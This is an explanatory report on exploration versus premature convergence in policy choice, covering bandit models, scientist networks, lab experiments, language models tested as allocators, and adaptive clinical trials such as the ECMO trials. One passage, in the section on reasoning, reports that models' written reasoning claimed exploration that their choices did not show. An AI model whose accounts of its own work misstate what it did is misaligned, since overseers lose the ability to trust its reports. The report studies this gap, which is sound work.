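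The simulation ran for 1,000 rounds. Hedden and Raghavan drew both success rates at random from a Beta(2,2) distribution, which is symmetric between 0 and 1 and peaks at 0.5. Two rates drawn this way differ by about 26 percentage points on average, so the typical choice was easier than the one between the two reading programmes. At the end, an observer pooled the results of all groups and ranked the arms. The observer identified the better arm more often when there were more groups, regardless of how many initial results the groups had shared.

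They also proved that, over a long enough horizon, one group with a common record is more likely than several separate groups to leave the observer with the wrong answer. The earlier proofs showed that a greedy group eventually settles on one arm. Let w be the probability that it settles on the worse arm, given the initial results.

- With a single group, the observer's chance of failure approaches w.
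- With k groups, all of them settle on the worse arm with probability w^k.
- If the groups end up on different arms, the observer gets ever more data on both and can tell which is better.
- If all of them settle on the better arm, the observer also ranks it first.

The observer's chance of failure with k groups is therefore at most w^k in the long run. For w = 0.3 and five groups, this bound is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%.

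This calculation is too optimistic if the shared initial results are misleading. In the earlier example with one pilot of each reading programme, the new programme's pilot fails and the old one's succeeds with probability 0.20. Every group that sees these results will choose the old programme for good, so w = 1 and adding groups does not reduce the risk. Separation helps when both pilots fail, because a single group then settles on the old programme about 45% of the time, but five groups all do so only about 2% of the time. Together, the two cases add 0.29 to the risk with one group and just over 0.20 with five. Having each group run its own pilots would reduce the risk further. If each group then had a one-in-three chance of settling on the wrong programme, all five would do so only 0.4% of the time.

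The groups do no better on average than a single group would. If each of five groups has a one-in-three risk of getting stuck on the worse programme, there is an 87% chance that at least one does, and on average a third of them do. The observer can see the mistake, but nobody in the model acts on it. In practice, somebody would have to compare the groups and tell them which programme works better, as an exchange does between islands.

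### Pooling evidence without pooling choices

In Hedden and Raghavan's hiring simulation, firms hire from the same 100 candidates in each of 200 rounds. Each firm hires one candidate per round, and no two firms can hire the same person in a round. After each round, every firm sees how all the hired candidates performed, so the firms can differ only in their starting information, which is five past results for each candidate. Firms that share one algorithm all start with the same five results, while firms with separate algorithms each start with their own five.

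When firms used separate algorithms, they had lower regret than when they shared one, and the impartial observer misplaced fewer candidates at the end. Both findings held for every number of firms that Hedden and Raghavan tried.

But the comparison gives the separate firms more evidence. Ten firms together start with fifty results per candidate, while the shared algorithm starts with five. The standard error of a candidate's estimated success rate is about 0.22 with five results and 0.07 with fifty. Hedden and Raghavan therefore also tested a shared algorithm that started with all fifty. This version, described earlier, had much lower regret than the separate firms and left the observer about equally well informed. Hedden and Raghavan conclude that a single system can outperform many if it combines their knowledge, but they doubt that this is always practical. For example, collecting every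 hiring manager's judgement might defeat the purpose of building an algorithm.

A ministry that already receives test results from every district could easily pool them. But the hiring result depends on a restriction that policies lack, which is that only one firm can hire each candidate. When ten firms agree on who is best, nine still have to hire somebody else, so the group keeps trying at least ten candidates. Forty districts that agree on the best reading programme can all adopt it, which ends the comparison. Hedden and Raghavan note this difference, and their theorem about separate groups covers cases where everyone is free to choose the same arm. A ministry can therefore gain from pooling its evidence, but it needs another way to keep several programmes in use.

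### Networks of scientists

Philosophers of science have studied groups in which each searcher sees the results of some others but not all. *The communication structure of epistemic communities* (Zollman, 2007) found that a community of scientists can be more reliable when its members know less about each other's results. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) describes the model in terms of doctors. The doctors know that an old drug works 50% of the time. A new one works 50.1% of the time, but they know only that its rate is either 50.1% or 49.9%.

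Each doctor starts with a random degree of belief that the new drug is better. In every round, each doctor gives 1,000 patients the drug they think is better, sees their own and their neighbours' results, and updates their belief by Bayes' rule. The doctors learn only from the new drug's results, because they already know how often the old drug works. If all the doctors come to prefer the old drug, they stop learning and never return to the new one.

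In a complete network, one unlucky batch of results for the new drug reaches all the doctors at once and may persuade them all to drop it. In a ring, only two neighbours see it, so some doctors elsewhere are likely to keep using the new drug and can later persuade the others to return to it. Zollman compared networks of three to ten members and found that members of sparser networks were more often right but took longer to agree.

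Rosenstock and colleagues reran the model across a wider range of settings, at least 10,000 times for each. With ten doctors each treating 1,000 patients per round, the ring's advantage was less than 2 percentage points when the new drug worked 51% of the time, and zero at 52.5% and above. The advantage also shrank as the number of doctors or patients grew. It never reversed in this model, but it was noticeable only when the evidence was scarce for the size of the difference between the drugs.

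Separating searchers could also slow them greatly. With 100 doctors and Zollman's original drugs, the complete network reached the right answer in 99.12% of runs and took 20 rounds on average. The ring was right in every run but took 1,977 rounds. If a tenth of the doctors were on the worse drug during those extra 1,957 rounds, they would lose 10 successful treatments per round, or about 19,600 in total. A wrong consensus would lose 100 treatments per round, and the ring's greater reliability would save 0.88% of these, so it would take more than 20,000 rounds to make up the loss.

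Dividing the gap between the options by the chance error in one round's pooled results gives a rough idea of where a policy would fall in this range. For ten doctors, the chance error is 0.5/√10,000 = 0.005. Zollman's gap of 0.001 is a fifth of that, and the gap at which the advantage vanished is five times that. Forty districts with one result each have a chance error of about 0.08, so the 0.1 gap between the reading programmes is 1.3 times the chance error. A gap of 0.02 would be a quarter of it, close to Zollman's case. Sparse connection is therefore most likely to help when the difference between options is small, which is also when a mistake does the least harm each year.

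Kummerfeld and Zollman later changed the model so that each of eight searchers usually chose the option with the better average but tried the other with a fixed probability. Rosenstock and colleagues confirmed that the ring did better when this probability was 5%, and the complete network when it was 35%, though both differences faded as the problem got easier. Searchers who rarely experiment need some separation to keep both options in use, while those who experiment often keep both in use anyway, and full sharing spreads what they learn.

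This is a good reason for a government to reserve a comparison group rather than withhold results from districts. The reserve guarantees continued results from the policy that looks worse, so the ministry can publish everything. In a 2016 preprint, Rosenstock and colleagues call reduced connection "a robustly poor recommendation". In the published version, they make the milder claim that the effect occurs in a small range of cases.

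In *Beliefs and Social Networks*, Zollman (2025) now also stresses that diversity helps only with difficult problems, and that many ways of maintaining it, such as sparse networks or very firm initial opinions, delay agreement. Some of these methods can also divide a community into camps that no longer learn from each other, and then the better policy might never spread.

Other simulations replace the two drugs with a landscape of hundreds or thousands of possible solutions. Many are local peaks, better than similar solutions but not the best overall. Zollman lists Lazer and Friedman's 2007 simulation among the studies in which diverse search helps. In their model, less successful searchers copy more successful ones. On complex problems, networks that spread solutions quickly did better at first but worse in the long run, because everyone soon settled on the same peak. Failure in FORK has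 the same cause, although Lazer and Friedman did not build their landscape around a single trap. Barkoczi and Galesic showed in 2016 that a network's effect also depends on how its members learn from one another.

*Learning, Diversity and Adaptation in Changing Environments* (2023) finds that when the best option changes over time, long-run average welfare is highest in networks with one large, closely connected group at the centre and much smaller groups around it. The small groups pass information to the large one through weak links. In these conditions, full connection and an even ring may not be ideal. A country could approximate the large-centre structure by keeping most communities on the current best policy and a few small groups on others, with the small groups making their own decisions.

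### How long to wait before copying

Delayed copying can preserve alternatives without anyone assigning communities to them. Suppose one of forty districts on a ring adopts a programme, and each adopter's neighbours copy it a year later. Two more districts then adopt it every year, and nine are still without it after fifteen years. If every district copied the first one immediately, all forty would have the programme within a year.

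The delay keeps communities on the worse policy for longer. Suppose twenty districts use the new reading programme and twenty use the old one, with success rates again of 60% and 50%. After some years, they compare results, and all forty permanently adopt whichever programme is ahead.

| | Compare after 1 year | Compare after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Targets missed while waiting | 2 | 20 |
| Chance of choosing the worse programme | 26% | 2% |
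| Expected total missed over 15 years | 17 | 20 |
| Expected total missed over 40 years | 43 | 23 |

Early copying is slightly better if the choice matters for only fifteen years, and waiting is much better if it matters for forty. If the country kept a comparison group after the switch, it could correct an early mistake and would have less need to wait.

The large gains in the island models are much harder to apply to policy. FORK has a trap that is almost impossible to leave, and the paths to the trap and the optimum are indistinguishable until an island reaches the trap or the optimum. Lässig and Sudholt also matched their migration interval to the known length of each block. A district that picks the wrong reading programme can usually buy another, so it is not trapped in this sense. A national pension system may be closer to FORK, because moving to a better design could require many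 changes at once. Theorems about islands cannot establish how common such traps are among real policies.

The islands' scores are also exact, so the optimum always replaces the trap when the two meet. Districts that compare programmes using a few years of test results may choose the worse one and spread it.

Finally, rejecting a string harms no one, and an island that spends a million rounds in the trap uses only computer time. In the reading example, however, pupils in twenty districts stay on the worse programme throughout the ten-year wait.

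## Laboratory experiments with people and language models

Simulated searchers copy one another by fixed rules. Real people might explore more, copy less or change their behaviour when they see what others are doing, so researchers have given groups of volunteers similar problems. Researchers have also tested language models, which a government might use to choose policies.

### Connected and divided groups

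In *Collaborative Learning in Networks*, Mason and Watts (2012) ran 256 web experiments with groups of 16 people. Each group searched a map for the spot with the highest payoff, and each person could see what a few others had found. The networks differed in how quickly a discovery could reach the whole group. Groups in fast networks did better, although simulations had predicted that slow networks would do better on a map like this, where searchers can settle on a good spot and miss the best one.

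*Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (Derex and Boyd, 2016) reports the opposite result from an experiment with 144 students in 24 groups of six. Each student had 72 trials of 25 seconds to develop a remedy for a virtual virus by combining three ingredients. Everyone began with the same six ingredients, which allow 56 combinations. Each combination earned a score, and two of the 56 also unlocked a new ingredient, A1 or B1. Combinations with A1 could lead to A2 and then A3, and B1 led to B2 and B3 in the same way. Progress beyond these required combining A3 and B3.

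In half the groups, all six students saw one another's results after every trial. In the other half, students worked in three separate pairs for the first 36 trials. After that, one student at a time visited another pair for three trials and then went back.

| Share of groups that discovered | Fully connected | Partly connected |
|---|---|---|
| A3 | 50% | 92% |
| B3 | 33% | 67% |
| Both | 0% | 58% |

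The last row refers to seven of the twelve partly connected groups, and all seven later combined the two ingredients. If connection made no difference, a split as uneven as seven to none would occur about 0.5% of the time.

Fully connected groups did better at first. Students usually adopted a new ingredient within two trials of its discovery, so all six soon moved along the same path. Anyone who then started on the other path would have earned less for a while. These groups produced their best remedy after only 35 trials on average.

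Separation did not guarantee variety either. In three of the five partly connected groups that failed, all three pairs had happened to take the same path. If each pair chose its path by tossing a coin, the probability of this would be 2 × (1/2)³ = 1/4, or three groups in twelve. With five separate pairs, it would be 1/16.

### Why the results conflict

Derex and Boyd attribute the conflicting results to differences between the tasks. On Mason and Watts's map, a person stuck on a mediocre spot could jump straight to a better one. In the remedy game, a student had to develop the second path step by step before it brought any benefit. Derex and Boyd also warn that copying was effortless in their game. Outside the laboratory, small isolated groups can lose skills they fail to pass on.

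How people copy may matter as much as the task. In *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, Barkoczi and Galesic (2016) simulated groups of 100 searchers on a problem with many local peaks. Each searcher looked at three others and considered either the best of their solutions or the most common one. The searcher adopted that solution if it scored higher than their own. Otherwise, the searcher changed one digit of their own solution and kept the change if it raised the score.

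Slow networks did better when searchers considered the best solution, and fast networks did better when searchers considered the most common one. As in Lazer and Friedman's simulation, copying the best solution soon brings everyone on a fast network to the same peak. The most common solution is often no better than the searcher's current one, so searchers who look for it experiment more themselves, and a fast network then helps spread the rare good solutions they find. Mason and Watts's participants were especially likely to copy a solution that several of their contacts shared, which would explain why fast networks helped them. Barkoczi and Galesic reproduced both results on Mason and Watts's map, but they inferred the participants' strategy from the published data and did not test it on people.

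Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, tested people in conditions much closer to the original simulations. They recruited 180 data scientists for eight paired contests in choosing which variables to include in a statistical model. With 14 variables, for example, there are 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possible models. Most groups had ten people. In one group of each pair, everyone saw the group's top four solutions, while in the other, each person saw only the solutions of four neighbours.

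After the first of 15 rounds, the average solution was 69% better in the fully connected groups. By the end, the less connected group was ahead in all eight contests, on both its best and its average solution. If the two networks were equally good, the probability of one of them winning all eight would be 2 × (1/2)⁸, or 0.8%. The less connected groups found the best possible model in four contests, and the fully connected groups found it in none.

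Members of both kinds of group experimented equally often. The less connected groups gained because their members started from more varied solutions, so the same number of experiments tested a wider range. The software also favoured these groups because it returned people to their earlier solution whenever an experiment lowered their score, so nobody could accept a temporary loss to reach a better solution. A ministry would create similar conditions if it published a league table and let districts keep only the changes that raised scores immediately.

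*Copy or collaborate?* (2025) describes a model in which people can use their connections either to copy solutions or to develop new ones together. Dense networks do better when members mostly collaborate, and sparse ones when they mostly copy. If members collaborate for at least one round before they start copying, a fully connected group beats a group arranged in a line on both its best and average solution. Districts might therefore share everything without settling too early if they first use one another's results to design new programmes and copy only later.

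### Eight histories of one market

In the remedy game, a combination earned the same score every time, so a group could not reject a good path because of one unlucky result. Luck has more influence when people follow one another's choices. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, built a website where 14,341 participants could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. The site randomly assigned some participants to an independent group, which saw only the names of the bands and songs, and the rest to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in each world.

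Different songs succeeded in different worlds. Salganik and colleagues used a song's popularity in the independent group as a measure of its quality, and found that quality only partly determined success. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the songs in between. In all eight worlds, downloads were more concentrated on a few songs than in the independent group. Both the differences between worlds and the concentration of downloads grew in a second experiment, where the site listed the songs by popularity instead of in random order.

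The researchers measured a song's unpredictability by averaging the differences in its share of downloads between every pair of worlds. A song with shares of 10%, 4% and 1% in three worlds would differ by 6, 9 and 3 percentage points, or 6 on average. Even groups treated identically differ a little by chance, so the researchers also split the independent group randomly into two halves, 1,000 times. The halves differed less than the worlds did.

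Researchers can compare 28 pairs of worlds when there are eight, but none when there is only one. Someone who saw only the first world in the example would find a song with 10% of all downloads, about five times the average share. They might reasonably conclude that listeners liked it best, though a few lucky early downloads that attracted followers could produce the same figures. Salganik and colleagues add that the more people know about others' choices, the more they seem to agree, which makes success look predictable in hindsight.

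Two of the researchers later tested the effect of early popularity directly. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, they showed participants an inverted popularity ranking. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

Suppose 35 of 40 districts have chosen the same reading programme. They may have recognised its quality, or they may have followed the first few districts. The country can't easily tell which, because it can observe only one sequence of choices. Test scores can help settle the question because they measure results, while download counts measure only popularity. But the scores help only while the other five districts keep using something else.

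### Language models as allocators

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue or answer the text it receives, called a prompt. To test one as an allocator, researchers describe the options in a prompt, add the record of past choices and results, and ask for the next choice. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) did this with five buttons, one of which paid out 60% of the time and the others 40%. In more than 60% of runs with a basic prompt, GPT-4 tried the best button only a handful of times and then stopped choosing it, much as a greedy allocator would. It explored well only when the prompt included a suggestion to explore, each button's average result instead of the raw history, and a request for step-by-step reasoning.

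Similar help did not reliably prevent premature convergence in a later test. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) asked three models to pass arithmetic questions to one of two helpers, who were right 60% and 50% of the time, like the two reading programmes. The prompt included each helper's success rate and number of trials, and a note that a helper with few trials might be underexplored. Even so, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 often gave nearly all of the 50 questions in a run to one helper, sometimes the worse one. GPT-5 explored somewhat more than the others.

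With rates this close, choosing the worse helper throughout means only 50 × 0.1 = 5 fewer correct answers, and no rule can reliably tell the two apart in 50 rounds. Qwen2.5-7B also made a much clearer mistake. It frequently gave nearly all the questions to a helper with a 10% success rate when the other's was 50%, which means about 20 fewer correct answers.

An explicit exploration rule helped a great deal. In a version where the two helpers succeeded 60% and 40% of the time, Qwen-7B mostly chose the worse one in the last ten rounds in half its runs. This fell to 23% of runs when the prompt included the formula for UCB, a method that favours options with uncertain results, and to zero when a separate program calculated the UCB scores. UCB did equally well without a language model, so a ministry that wants reliable exploration could let the formula choose.

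Training is another possible remedy. Krishnamurthy and colleagues cite studies in which models of a similar design learned to explore by training on records of learning algorithms or experts performing related tasks. They describe such training as laborious, expensive and possibly specific to the task.

### Order, names and reasoning

Models can also settle on one option when all the options are equally good. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 repeatedly choose which of two planets to search for gold, each with a 25% chance of success. They ran 200 simulations of 100 trials per condition and allowed only a one-letter answer. With the least random setting, each model chose one planet at least 80% of the time in at least 90% of its simulations. The models almost always chose planet X first, and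 an early success there tended to keep them on it.

Averages can hide this. In one setting, DeepSeek chose each planet 50% of the time across all runs, but the standard deviation was 45 percentage points, so most runs went almost entirely one way. People in an earlier experiment also split their choices about evenly, but with a standard deviation of only 18 points. Since the planets were equally good, the models lost no gold by sticking to one. A ministry that stuck to one of two equally good policies wouldn't see lower test results either, but it would no longer have a comparison group.

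When planet X paid out 75% of the time and planet Y 25%, the models chose X in 95% to 98% of trials at the same setting. These figures probably overstate how well the models learned, because X was also the planet they tended to try first. After a failure, DeepSeek and Gemini-2.5 switched only 1% to 2% of the time, and GPT-4.1 about 10%. Rarely rechecking Y does little harm if the odds stay the same, but it would make a model slow to respond if Y improved. Making the answers more random worked poorly as a way to explore. At the most random setting, Gemini-2.5 chose the better planet only 65% of the time, and its successes fell from 74 per 100 trials to 50.

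Real policies also have names and reputations, which may appear in a model's training text. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) gave options helpful or misleading names and measured regret over nine turns on a normalised scale, where 0 means no loss. With three options, misleading names raised the regret of Qwen3-32B from 0.00 to 0.79 and that of OLMo-3.1-32B from 0.04 to 0.79. The regret of Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which tried nearly all the options, rose only from 0.13 to 0.27. In a version about clothing, OLMo-3.1-32B tried just one of the three misleadingly named options and had a regret of 1.00. A model trained on many articles praising a reading programme might likewise never try the alternative.

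Newer models still have trouble with exploration, at least when they answer with little or no reasoning. *Explore or Confirm?* (2026) tested how well models decide what to measure when measurements are noisy, and divided their losses into exploration loss and selection loss. GPT-6.1 Sol, released in September 2026, had an exploration loss of 0.93 and a selection loss of 0.16. The figures were 1.02 and 0.12 for Opus 4.7, and the gap was smaller for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 0.70 and 0.38. Judging by these labels, the models lost more by measuring the wrong options than by choosing badly among those they had measured. All of them ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, so they might do better with more.

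Evidence on whether reasoning helps is mixed. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (2025) found that leading reasoning models did better than other models, though they tended to be slow or expensive. But *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found that reasoning strengthened the bias against exploration. The models' written reasoning mentioned exploring in 92% of cases, yet a stronger stated intention to explore was associated with newer or rarer choices only when the models had a tool that estimated uncertainty. An official who supervises an AI allocator should therefore count the districts on each policy, because the system's explanations may misrepresent how much it explores.

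### When a model writes the options

An allocator can explore extensively and still learn little if all its options are variations on one idea. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* found language models useful for proposing a short list of candidates from a very large set, which an ordinary bandit algorithm could then test. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, examined what happens when a model has to keep producing new variants.

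They gave a model a short program for moving a simulated agent around a grid and asked for a mutated version. They then asked the model to mutate that version, and so on for 300 steps. They accepted every valid program, however well it worked, so selection could not cause any loss of variety. When comparing structures, they ignored details such as directions and actions, so "if there is a wall ahead, turn left; otherwise move forward" counted as the same structure as "if there is a hazard on the right, stop; otherwise turn right".

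The main experiment used Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite with 50 differently worded prompts and three starting programs, for a total of 150 chains. In 87% of the chains, the model produced fewer than 20 different structures, so at least 280 of the 300 mutations in each of those chains returned to a structure that had already appeared. For comparison, Gurkan and colleagues ran a classical operator, which replaces a random part of the program with randomly generated code. It produced about 143 structures per chain, so the model's low count was not due to the small programming language.

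The number of structures depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. When prompted for "exploratory modifications", the model averaged 140 structures, about as many as the classical operator. When prompted for "a small mutation", it averaged 1.7. Even prompts with similar meanings could give very different results, so the researchers recommend testing each one.

They also compared seven model settings: Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5 Mini, each with and without reasoning, and Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as one structure in 300 steps, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced as many as 225. Reasoning increased variety in both Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5 Mini. These comparisons are tentative because each setting had only four chains, one per prompt.

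Programs with the same structure can also behave quite differently, and Gurkan and colleagues did not run the programs to check whether they did. A ministry that asks a model for forty new reading programmes could face the same uncertainty, because the lesson plans might have different books and timetables but the same teaching method.

### From small tasks to whole communities

Experimenters can randomly assign whole groups to different networks, start them from the same point and repeat the process eight times. No government can do this with a country, so these experiments provide unusually good evidence of cause and effect. But the results depend on the task. Faster sharing helped on Mason and Watts's map, while full sharing hurt in the remedy game, and a ministry rarely knows which task its own problem resembles.

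The stakes were also small. Derex and Boyd's students earned about €15 on average and lost 25 seconds on a failed trial. Children lose a year to a failed reading programme, so officials may explore much less than volunteers do. Players in the remedy game saw their scores immediately and the payoffs never changed, so the game cannot show how groups would cope with harms that appear late or with a policy that stops working.

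Small tests are more informative about AI allocators, because a ministry can test the same system it plans to use. It could run thousands of simulations of forty districts in which the best policy is known, delay some of the results and change the policies' effects halfway through. It should also vary the order and names of the policies, since both can influence a model's choices. If the system often abandons the best policy in these simple conditions, the ministry has little reason to trust it with real districts.

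Passing is weaker evidence, because even with no failures in 30 runs, the true failure rate could be almost 10%. The model also makes only one choice at a time in the bandit tests described above, so they cannot show whether it would put all forty districts on the same programme in a given year, as UCB1 would.

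## Trials that moved people toward the apparent winner

Medical researchers must divide patients between treatments before they know which is better, and patients may die on the worse one. Most clinical trials assign patients to treatments in fixed proportions. Response-adaptive randomisation instead raises the chance of receiving a treatment as its results improve, so fewer patients get the one that seems to be failing.

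Robertson, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, trace the idea of moving patients toward the apparently better treatment back to Thompson sampling. The approach is very popular in machine learning but rare in medicine, where statisticians disagree sharply about it. One paper they quote advises researchers to "Just Say No". Many critics still cite a 1985 trial of twelve newborns.

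### Twelve newborns

Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) draws blood out of the body, adds oxygen and pumps it back. Several hospitals had used it to treat babies with severe persistent pulmonary hypertension, in which too little blood flows through the lungs to pick up oxygen. *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit* (Ware, 1989) recounts that these hospitals reported survival rates of 80% or more with ECMO, for babies they believed had at most a 20% chance of surviving without it. None of the reports included a comparison group.

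Robert Bartlett and colleagues at the University of Michigan wanted such a group, but were reluctant to keep assigning half the babies to a treatment that looked much worse. They used a rule called randomised play-the-winner, which works like drawing balls from an urn:

1. The urn starts with one ball for each treatment.
2. For each new baby, the researchers draw a ball, give that treatment and put the ball back.
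3. If the baby survives, they add a ball for the same treatment. If the baby dies, they add one for the other treatment.

| Baby | Chance of ECMO | Treatment | Outcome | Balls afterwards (ECMO : conventional) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | ECMO | Survived | 2 : 1 |
| 2 | 2/3 | Conventional | Died | 3 : 1 |
| 3 | 3/4 | ECMO | Survived | 4 : 1 |
| 4 to 10 | 4/5, rising to 10/11 | ECMO | All survived | 11 : 1 |

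Two more babies received ECMO after the trial had reached its planned ten, and they survived too. Such a lopsided allocation was not very unlikely. After the second baby, the chance that the next eight would all get ECMO, if each one survived, was 3/4 × 4/5 × … × 10/11 = 3/11, or 27%.

The researchers had designed the trial to pick the better treatment, and had calculated that ten babies would give at least a 95% chance of doing so if the survival rates differed by 40 percentage points or more. The trial picked ECMO, but it provided almost no evidence about how babies would have done without it. The only baby on conventional treatment was also the sickest in the trial. That baby died, so the 95% confidence interval for conventional survival runs from 0 to 97.5%. All eleven babies on ECMO survived, which gives an interval from about 72% to 100%, overlapping the first.

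Doctors had to rely on old records for comparison, and conventional treatment might have improved since then. In the same year, another hospital reported that all 15 of its babies with the condition had survived on a modified form of conventional ventilation. Ware and a colleague also objected that, under a rule that always produces a winner, the new treatment would be declared the winner half the time even if both were equally good. The statistician Donald Berry disagreed in a comment published with Ware's paper. Berry thought that the Michigan results and the historical evidence together were ample, and that assigning more babies to conventional treatment was unethical.

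### Three later trials

Ware and colleagues at two Harvard hospitals ran a second trial. They assigned babies in equal proportions until four had died in either group, and then gave all later babies the other treatment. Four of the ten babies on conventional treatment died, and none of the nine on ECMO did. The next 20 babies all received ECMO, and one died.

According to the hospitals' own records, 11 of 13 babies with the severe form had died on conventional treatment in 1982 and 1983, a death rate of 85%, compared with 40% in the trial. Ware acknowledges that the researchers had searched the records for a group with high mortality, which biased the figure upwards. Compared with the old records, ECMO would have looked about twice as beneficial as it did compared with babies treated at the same time, although the 40% is a rough estimate based on only ten babies.

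Some colleagues thought random assignment should have continued after the fourth death, because the last 20 babies had no comparison group. Ware concedes that an ordinary trial with ten babies in each group would have met nearly the same statistical targets. The researchers had rejected that design because eight or more babies on conventional treatment might have died.

Doctors still disagreed about ECMO when British researchers began a much larger trial in 1993. *UK collaborative randomised trial of neonatal extracorporeal membrane oxygenation* (UK Collaborative ECMO Trial Group, 1996) describes the trial, which enrolled 185 babies from 55 hospitals. Of the 93 assigned to ECMO, 30 died (32%), compared with 54 of the 92 assigned to conventional care (59%). *Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation for severe respiratory failure in newborn infants* (Elbourne, Field and Mugford, 2002) combined these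 results with the Michigan and Harvard trials and a small one in Syracuse, and found that ECMO reduced the risk of death by 56%. That figure depended almost entirely on the British trial. Children assigned to ECMO in the British trial were also less likely to have died or become severely disabled by age four.

The apparent winner of 1985 was therefore the better treatment, but researchers needed another eleven years to establish this convincingly. If the conventional group in the British trial had died at the same rate as the ECMO group, about 24 more babies would have survived. A more even split in Michigan might not have prevented this, because ten babies are a very small sample however researchers divide them. Still, because the Michigan trial protected its own patients so well, later trials had to make the comparison.

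### When the experts stop disagreeing

Ware, citing the ethicist Benjamin Freedman, describes equipoise as genuine uncertainty about which of two treatments is better. Doctors use it to justify random assignment because, while it lasts, nobody knowingly gives a patient the inferior treatment. But a single doctor's uncertainty may vanish after a few good results, so Freedman proposed clinical equipoise, which depends on disagreement among experts. A doctor who privately favours ECMO may continue to enrol babies as long as informed colleagues disagree, and the trial should stop once the evidence is strong enough to resolve that disagreement.

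Many trials have a separate committee that watches the results as they accumulate, because the treating doctors are poorly placed to judge them. In the British ECMO trial, an independent data-monitoring committee advised stopping early because ECMO had a clear advantage.

A committee still has to decide how much evidence is enough. After the first 19 babies in the Harvard trial, a standard significance test gave a p-value of 0.054, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Some statisticians would have continued until the result was significant. Ware instead calculated how the evidence should change the beliefs of someone who initially thought it equally likely that ECMO was better, worse or the same.

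| | Before the trial | After 19 babies |
|---|---|---|
| ECMO is better | 33% | 89% |
| No difference | 33% | 10% |
| ECMO is worse | 33% | 1% |

Ware concluded that further random assignment would be hard to defend. Parents would have had little reason to accept it when there was an 89% chance that ECMO was better and a 1% chance that it was worse.

Equipoise also provides an argument against adaptive assignment. An equal split is fair while experts are uncertain which treatment is better, but once they are no longer uncertain, no patient should have even a small chance of getting the worse one. The tenth Michigan baby still had a 1 in 11 chance of conventional treatment. A defender of adaptive trials can reply that uncertainty comes in degrees, so the odds of assignment should change with it. But if the odds become very uneven, a few patients receive the apparently worse treatment and contribute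 little to the comparison. Ware's design avoided this by switching all new patients to the apparently better treatment at once.

Experts can read the same evidence differently, so the standard does not give a single stopping date. Berry thought the question was settled before the Harvard trial began, while British doctors still considered it open in 1993.

### Biased averages and neglected options

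Adaptive assignment can also distort averages. Suppose a policy succeeds half the time, and a ministry tries it once, then a second time only if the first trial succeeds.

| Results | Probability | Recorded average |
|---|---|---|
| Failure, then no second trial | 0.50 | 0 |
| Success, then failure | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Success, then success | 0.25 | 1 |

The expected recorded average is 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.375, below the true rate of 0.5. As with greedy allocation, more data can correct a lucky start but not an unlucky one. Robertson and colleagues call this kind of bias a key consideration for adaptive trials.

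A second bias arises when conditions change during the trial. In a hypothetical trial, an old and a new reading programme are equally good. In the first year, twenty districts use each one and all score 60. In the second year, the ministry assigns 36 districts to the new programme and 4 to the old, and an easier test raises every score to 70. Pooled over both years, the new programme averages (20 × 60 + 36 × 70)/56 = 66.4 and the old one (20 × 60 + 4 × 70)/24 = 61.7. The new programme seems almost 5 points better only because more of its results come from the easier year. Ware warned that any adaptive scheme can produce this bias if the patients change over time.

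Comparing the programmes within each year removes the second bias, but only if some districts are still using each programme. Researchers can ensure this by guaranteeing every programme a minimum share of assignments, such as 10%. The minimum share also lets them correct the first bias by weighting each result by one divided by the probability of the assignment that produced it. If a failed policy has a 10% chance of a second trial, the result of that trial counts ten times, to make up for the nine cases out of ten in which the trial does not happen.

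These corrections make estimates right on average over many repetitions, but any single estimate can still be very noisy. With 36 districts on one programme and 4 on the other, the standard error of the comparison is σ√(1/36 + 1/4) ≈ 0.53σ, compared with 0.32σ for an even split. A minimum share also helps only if the trial is large enough. In a trial of ten babies, a 10 per cent minimum guarantees a comparison group of only one baby, the same number as in the Michigan trial.

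### Giving the leader no more than half

If the goal of a trial is to choose a policy for everyone afterwards, assigning most participants to the apparent best option can be counterproductive. Kasy and Sautmann (2021), in *Adaptive Treatment Assignment in Experiments for Policy Choice*, point out that Thompson sampling soon yields little information about the other options. Thompson sampling gives each option a share of participants equal to p, its current probability of being the best. They propose a modified version, exploration sampling, which makes the share proportional to p(1 − p).

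Suppose a ministry has three reading policies with probabilities of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05. The products p(1 − p) add up to 0.335, and each policy's share is its product divided by that total.

| Policy | p | p(1 − p) | New share | Districts out of 40, Thompson | Districts out of 40, exploration sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.1600 | 48% | 32 | 19 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.1275 | 38% | 6 | 15 |
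| C | 0.05 | 0.0475 | 14% | 2 | 6 |

The extra districts go mainly to B, the closest rival, where a mistake is most likely. Even if A's probability rose to 0.99, with 0.008 for B and 0.002 for C, the shares would be about 50%, 40% and 10%.

Exploration sampling never assigns more than half of participants to one policy. If the leading policy has probability p of being best, its share is proportional to the product p(1 − p). Each rival's probability is at most 1 − p, so the factor it is multiplied by (1 minus that probability) is at least p. The rivals' probabilities add up to 1 − p, so their products total at least p(1 − p), which is at least as much as the leader's. With only two policies, the products are equal, and exploration sampling splits participants evenly.

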